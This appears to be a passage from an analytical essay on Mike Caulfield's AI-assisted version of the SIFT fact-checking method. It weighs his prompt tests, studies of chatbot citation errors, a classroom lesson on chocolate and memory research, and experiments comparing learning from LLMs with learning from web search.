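Caulfield's main evidence comes from tests he ran in the summer of 2025, when he was working on the Google curriculum and looking for the simplest habit that would improve AI Mode's answers. He ran over a thousand tests and graded the results with an automatic rater he built. He reports that almost any neutral follow-up, even "What should a person know about this issue?", improved the answer on average, sometimes dramatically. Evidence-focused follow-ups were the most useful for the kind of checking he teaches.

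He says a second prompt helps because it gives the AI more time and context, and often directs it to the part of the question that matters. In a passage quoted on the blog kau.sh, he compares this to any good investigation, in which people weigh rival explanations until no new ones appear and the evidence clearly favours one.

The result is plausible, and a thousand tests is far more than most people who recommend prompts have run. But Caulfield was recalling it without his list in front of him, and he gives no average improvement or error rate for the rater. In a reply to a reader, he says he usually tests prompts by investigating a difficult claim himself, deciding what evidence a good answer must include and which positions are reasonable, and comparing the AI's answers with that reference. This checks the answers against real research, but the person who designed the prompts also decides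 what counts as a good answer. A longer answer might also score better simply because it mentions more of the required evidence.

He also says he has tested the prompts on specific claims and only thinks they would work on open-ended questions. The reader who asked about this mostly used AI to get answers rather than to check claims she already had, as most people probably do.

More turns may not always help. LLMs can do worse when they receive a task in pieces over a long conversation, because they guess early and build on the guess. Caulfield's routine partly avoids this by putting the whole claim into the first message. Someone else still needs to test his finding, ideally by comparing a neutral follow-up with a single, carefully written prompt of the same length.

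### Where the links fail

Tracking is the step that lets a user check the AI against something outside it, and the step where Caulfield has found AI weakest. He told Stachowiak that provenance, or where information came from, is "a little bit of a bolt on afterthought" for these systems.

Independent tests support what he says. *AI-generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes DeepTRACE, a test in which Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce put 303 queries to public AI tools. In the search modes, about a quarter to nearly half of the claims lacked support in the sources the tools cited. In the long reports from one "deep research" tool, 97.5% of the claims lacked such support.

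The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found problems in nearly half, according to HaystackID's *Beyond the Hype*. The assistants were improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% between rounds, and only one answer lacked a direct link, down from 25 in the previous round. Both studies tested tools from 2025, and current ones may well do better. But DeepTRACE measured whether the linked page backs up the claim, and an answer can fail that test even with a link after every sentence.

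Sometimes a chatbot gives no sources to track down. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they* found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search. After one of Caulfield's posts, a librarian tried a reader's example and got sources from Gemini, but only answers from ChatGPT and Copilot. She concluded that she should check an LLM's answers outside the LLM.

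Caulfield found the most worrying fault himself when he checked the links Deep Background gave on Gemini 2.5. The model was inventing links, but only from around the tenth or eleventh. If he had clicked just the first few, he said, he would have recommended Gemini. He told Panke that people who design prompts should take something like 50 responses and open all 20 links in each. AI Mode had moved to Gemini 3 by November 2025, so this fault may be gone.

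The episode is still a reason to avoid casual spot checks. A student who opened the first three links in one of those answers would have found them sound and trusted the rest. It makes more sense to open the link for the statement the student plans to rely on, wherever it appears.

### Permission to stop

In November 2025, Caulfield wrote that students "always want to eventually ground claims outside the LLM". But in the Bowlero post, he tells readers they can stop after the evidence-focused follow-up, before opening a single source. He says that by then they have done more than 99% of the population. He gives no source for that number and presumably means it as encouragement.

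An English teacher at a community college was uneasy about this. She had grown up hearing that microwave ovens were bad for people's health. When she asked AI for the evidence, it gave her a page describing a scientific consensus that they are safe and another from specialists in radiation protection. Her instinct was to check that both sources were credible, and she asked, "Am I overthinking this?"

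Caulfield's post says that SIFT has always been "additive", meaning that each step is useful even if the user stops there. He recommends the remaining moves when people plan to share a claim, when something important depends on it, or when it has stirred strong feelings. By that standard the teacher wasn't overthinking, at least if she meant to act on the answer or teach it. Common Sense Media's lesson *How to SIFT with AI* is stricter and keeps the original four steps. Students may use AI to find sources and counterevidence, but they have to confirm what it tells them against the original source.

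The additive argument is right on average if AI answers are right much more often than they are wrong. It doesn't hold for every claim, because a confident error can leave someone worse off than not checking. In experiments with political headlines, the researchers He, Horne and Nevo found that people followed a chatbot's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. The stakes are also hard to judge in advance. Someone who looks up a supplement out of curiosity may start taking it a month later, remembering the answer but forgetting that they never opened a source.

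When people stop early, the AI has found, selected and summarised the evidence, and they have only read the summary. "Support, not replace" is a generous description of that. Caulfield accepts stopping early because he is comparing these people with those who check nothing, and it seems reasonable for a passing question about bowling alleys.

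## Does this method teach judgement or hand it to the machine?

Someone who is only curious about bowling alleys loses little by letting AI do most of the checking. Students have more to lose, because they check claims in class to get better at checking. Many teachers therefore worry about cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do and learn from.

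Caulfield shares the worry. He told Stachowiak that people reason with facts they already know, and that they learn many of those facts by digging through details. If AI handles both the details and the reasoning, students can finish a question without learning the underlying facts or struggling with the argument, which leaves them no better prepared for the next question.

Caulfield replies that offloading and scaffolding are two sides of the same coin, since in both something else does part of the work. Scaffolding is the temporary help a teacher gives with the parts of a task a learner can't do yet. It lets learners concentrate on the part they are trying to learn, and the help gradually goes away. Caulfield thinks whether AI offloads a student's work or scaffolds it depends on how the teacher structures the lesson.

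That seems right, but it commits Caulfield to taking the help away at some point. He says only that this will happen slowly and "hopefully".

### The journey and the apprentice

Caulfield also wants to keep what he calls the "journey" of an investigation. He noticed its importance while using the "another round" command he had designed for Deep Background. When the model reported that the second round had turned up concerning information, he was surprised to feel relieved, and he found the result easier to absorb than a perfect first answer might have been. He is happy for AI to read a hundred documents for him, but he wants users to see the findings change as they ask better questions, as when a follow-up reveals that popular sources call a comet alien technology while scientific sources are clear that it's a comet.

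Caulfield's evidence here is his own experience, and a feeling of discovery doesn't prove that someone has learned. He does use surprise in his teaching, though. Stachowiak described students who looked up The Onion, found that it was satire, and then didn't know what to do with that. Caulfield had seen the same thing, and he began asking students to say beforehand what kind of source they expected. A student who expected a newspaper and finds satire has something to explain. A teacher could do the same with AI by having students guess what the evidence will show before they ask for it.

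Caulfield also thinks AI can make the student a kind of apprentice. Students usually see a sociologist's finished paper but seldom how the sociologist thought the question through. Caulfield says an LLM can imitate that thinking on demand, and does it fairly well for standard questions.

Caulfield is developing an exercise on a scene in the 1927 film *Wings* that people often call the first gay kiss in mainstream cinema. He asked AI Mode to read the scene like a historian. The answer gave three possible explanations: men in films of the period could show unusual tenderness at a deathbed, soldiers in the First World War developed a "trench intimacy", and silent film actors exaggerated every emotion. The answer also covered what the scene may have meant to some audiences, whatever the film-makers intended. Students then look for other deathbed scenes, or for papers that discuss trench intimacy.

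That last search is essential because "trench intimacy" might be an established idea among historians or just a plausible phrase from the model. The exercise is also less like an apprenticeship than Caulfield suggests, because students see a list of conclusions a historian might reach but not how a historian would reach them.

### The Chocolate Memory lesson

Caulfield's most developed example is a lesson he calls Chocolate Memory, which he ran with audiences at Simmons and Trinity in November 2025. It starts with the news story about chocolate and memory, and participants consider whether the research shows what people think it shows. They click a prepared link to get a first AI answer, skip the answer, and follow its links to the paper. The teacher asks whether the paper is recent and whether it appeared in a journal, and has participants notice that its highlights leave out chocolate.

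Students then copy a prompt instructing the AI to evaluate the evidence for a claim, match the evidence to rebuttals in a table, and rate its strength. The prompt has a blank for the claim, and each student has to decide what to put there. "Eating chocolate improves memory" covers much more research than the narrow claim "This study shows chocolate increases recall." Caulfield says students find it hard to word a claim, so he treats this as part of the lesson.

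Next, students discuss in pairs which evidence in their tables they find compelling and what they would like to look into. According to one row of Caulfield's table, the bitter taste of a flavanol dose might have caused some of the effect. Students could ask whether that summary is correct and, if it is, whether sugar would cancel the benefit. The table also included a long-term study of older adults that sounded promising, but the participants took supplements, not chocolate. The class is soon discussing how much weight to give a study of mice compared with a brain-scan study of people.

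| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose the story and write the prompt | Teacher |
| Find pages about the study | AI |
| Follow the links to the paper and notice that it concerns flavanols | Students |
| Word the claim | Students |
| Find the evidence and the rebuttals | AI |
| Rate the strength of the evidence | AI |
| Decide what is convincing and what to check next | Students, in pairs and then as a class |

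Caulfield expects some people to say the students aren't thinking at all. He replies that picking out the most important questions about a paper's methods takes years of experience, so students couldn't do it alone. Once they have the questions, they can check the evidence, weigh it and put it together. He expects that with enough guided practice they will learn to find the questions themselves.

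This defends most of the table well, but not the row in which the AI rates the evidence. Weighing evidence is the judgement the lesson is supposed to teach, and students see the AI's ratings before forming their own. A teacher could fix this by deleting the request for ratings, having each pair rate the evidence, and only then asking the AI to do it. To reduce the AI's support further, a later lesson could have students write their own rebuttals before seeing any from the AI.

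Librarians who adopted the lesson would spend less time teaching search keywords and more time teaching students to word claims and tell kinds of evidence apart. They would also have to break the habit Caulfield sees in students of asking one question and taking whatever comes back as the answer.

They would also need more subject knowledge. For SIFT lessons, Caulfield often chose examples with clear outcomes because class left little time for nuance. He finds that AI makes it easy to build an exercise around a messier question. But a discussion of flavanols soon reaches the difference between studies that observe what people eat and studies that give them something to eat, and someone has to be able to explain it. It may be best for librarians to teach such lessons with a subject lecturer. Caulfield did something similar in 2017, when he helped build SIFT into a family studies course.

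### What people learn from search and from AI

Researchers can run the comparison Caulfield proposed in August 2025 by watching people use either AI or a search engine and then testing what they know. Several teams have run experiments of roughly this kind, and none found a clear advantage for AI.

The largest body of evidence comes from Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), covers seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 people. In most of the experiments, participants learned about a practical topic from either an LLM or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice for a friend.

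Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes a series of experiments, the first of which had 1,104 participants and was about planting a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, people who used LLM summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and put less thought into the advice they wrote than people who used web search. Their advice was also shorter, less factual and more generic, according to Melumad in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found the advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

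To test whether the Google users had simply seen more varied information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some got ordinary results and others got an AI Overview. The differences remained in both experiments. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves, and that a summary removes this work.

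In one of their experiments, Melumad and Yun gave people a version of GPT that supplied live web links with its summaries. Melumad reports that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used standard Google. This result is especially awkward for Caulfield, who counts on links to lead people out of the chatbot. A teacher who wants students to open the sources will probably have to make it a step in the lesson, as Caulfield does with the chocolate paper.

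Web-traffic data are more encouraging. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people who adopt LLMs visit a wider range of websites and increasingly combine LLMs with ordinary search. This is compatible with Melumad and Yun's result, because someone can visit more sites overall and still open few of the links under any one answer. Traffic data can't show what people learned from the sites.

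Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and text-analysis tools, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. This is not quite Caulfield's test. He wants to know whether someone understands a debate, and advice about planting vegetables reveals little about that.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, came closer. They had 194 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to research one of four debated statements, such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms". Before and after the research, participants listed arguments for and against the statement and explained their own position. The chatbot users listed an average of 2.8 new arguments and the search users 2.6. Both groups scored about 2.8 on a four-point scale of critical reasoning. Neither difference was significant, although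 the chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task and the search users about five and a half.

People already know many of the arguments about school uniforms, so they may have had little to learn from either tool. The researchers also didn't test whether participants knew how good the evidence was for the arguments they listed. Still, this result counts against the idea that using a chatbot always makes people's understanding shallower.

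*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 20 university students learned how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The students wrote an essay before and after ten minutes of learning, and two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool the students had used. Essays improved with both tools. Of the seven measures, only accuracy differed significantly between the tools, averaging 4.1 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.6 with Google. A small difference on one measure, in a study of 20 students, is weak evidence that ChatGPT works better.

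Some students asked ChatGPT for an example or a simpler explanation, which helped them with something they couldn't yet follow. One asked it to put everything it had said into "one flowing, cohesive essay". Caulfield would call the first kind of request scaffolding and the second offloading, even though the students were using the same tool on the same task.

In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, and kept diaries. Google's AI Overviews were turned off. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were small because only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study.

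Participants had to interpret a nutrition label for one question. The groups had done about equally well on it at the start, but by the end 95% of the Google group answered correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label.

The diaries also show that people checked information far less when they used ChatGPT. Google users described choosing information by its credibility in 43 of 140 entries, and ChatGPT users in none of 98. Google users checked something against another source in 27 entries, and ChatGPT users in three. One person asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should have, got a meal plan followed by an offer of a grocery list, and planned to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study. This is a clear case of offloading, though perhaps a reasonable choice for someone who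 only wants to decide what to eat.

In these experiments, participants used the tools as they liked or with minimal instructions, and none of the researchers taught them anything like Caulfield's method. Divekar and colleagues gave no directions on using either tool. In the experiment with 1,979 people, Melumad and Yun allowed only one query, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. The results show what people tend to do without such training, but not whether Caulfield's lessons would change that.

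Broader research on AI in education is fairly encouraging. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many earlier studies. All four associated LLM use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But one of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy and agency, qualities closer to what Caulfield hopes to build.

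### Objections from colleagues and readers

Some of the caution comes from Caulfield's co-author, Wineburg. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) urge schools to slow down, comparing much current AI teaching to putting people in a Formula 1 car before they have a licence. They argue that training rewards chatbots for sounding certain rather than saying "I don't know" (the three words of the title), while schools should teach students to handle uncertainty and weigh evidence. In a pilot study, students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and one wrote approvingly that it gave "a detailed response".

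Yet Wineburg and Ziv also think AI can supply context very well when people know how to prompt it, and they recommend Caulfield's request for the evidence for and against a claim. Their group is experimenting with lessons on getting chatbots to cite sources and look for expert ones. So they differ from Caulfield mainly over how fast schools should adopt AI. Caulfield thinks students will use these tools anyway and that somebody has to show them how. He does not object to teachers keeping AI out of their own classes.

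A reader of Caulfield's post on 1990s comedies pointed out that his investigation had drawn on a lot of knowledge, and that it is hard to get students to work from knowledge that deep. Caulfield thinks people can start without knowing the answer, because they often learn from a flawed first attempt what to ask next. But he writes that most of what they need to know has little to do with the tool. He has compared AI to spreadsheets rather than programming, and he accepts that it helps people with expertise the most.

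The comedy example supports the reader's view. Caulfield knew that the supposed surge needed checking and that a public database could test it. A student might have written down Claude's first answer without checking it. In the chocolate lesson, the teacher avoids this problem by supplying the right prompt, so the lesson doesn't show what students would ask on their own.

Weak readers may have the most trouble with this method. Poor reading comprehension already held some students back when they used SIFT, and a table of evidence and rebuttals is not easy to read. But AI can explain a difficult passage in simpler words, as some of Divekar's students asked it to. This might let weak readers join a discussion they would otherwise miss, but it might also mean they get less of the reading practice they need.

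Caulfield had not tested SIFT for AI in classrooms when he proposed it. His evidence for the chocolate lesson is that faculty members at his workshops liked it and asked how they could get it into every general education class. The trials of the original SIFT can't show whether the AI version teaches judgement, because the students in those trials did searching and reading that AI now does. In a fair trial, some classes would learn his AI method and others would learn SIFT with a search engine. All the students would then judge new claims, first with AI and then without it. If the AI classes did well only when they had the AI, the lessons would have taught them to use a tool without improving their own judgement.
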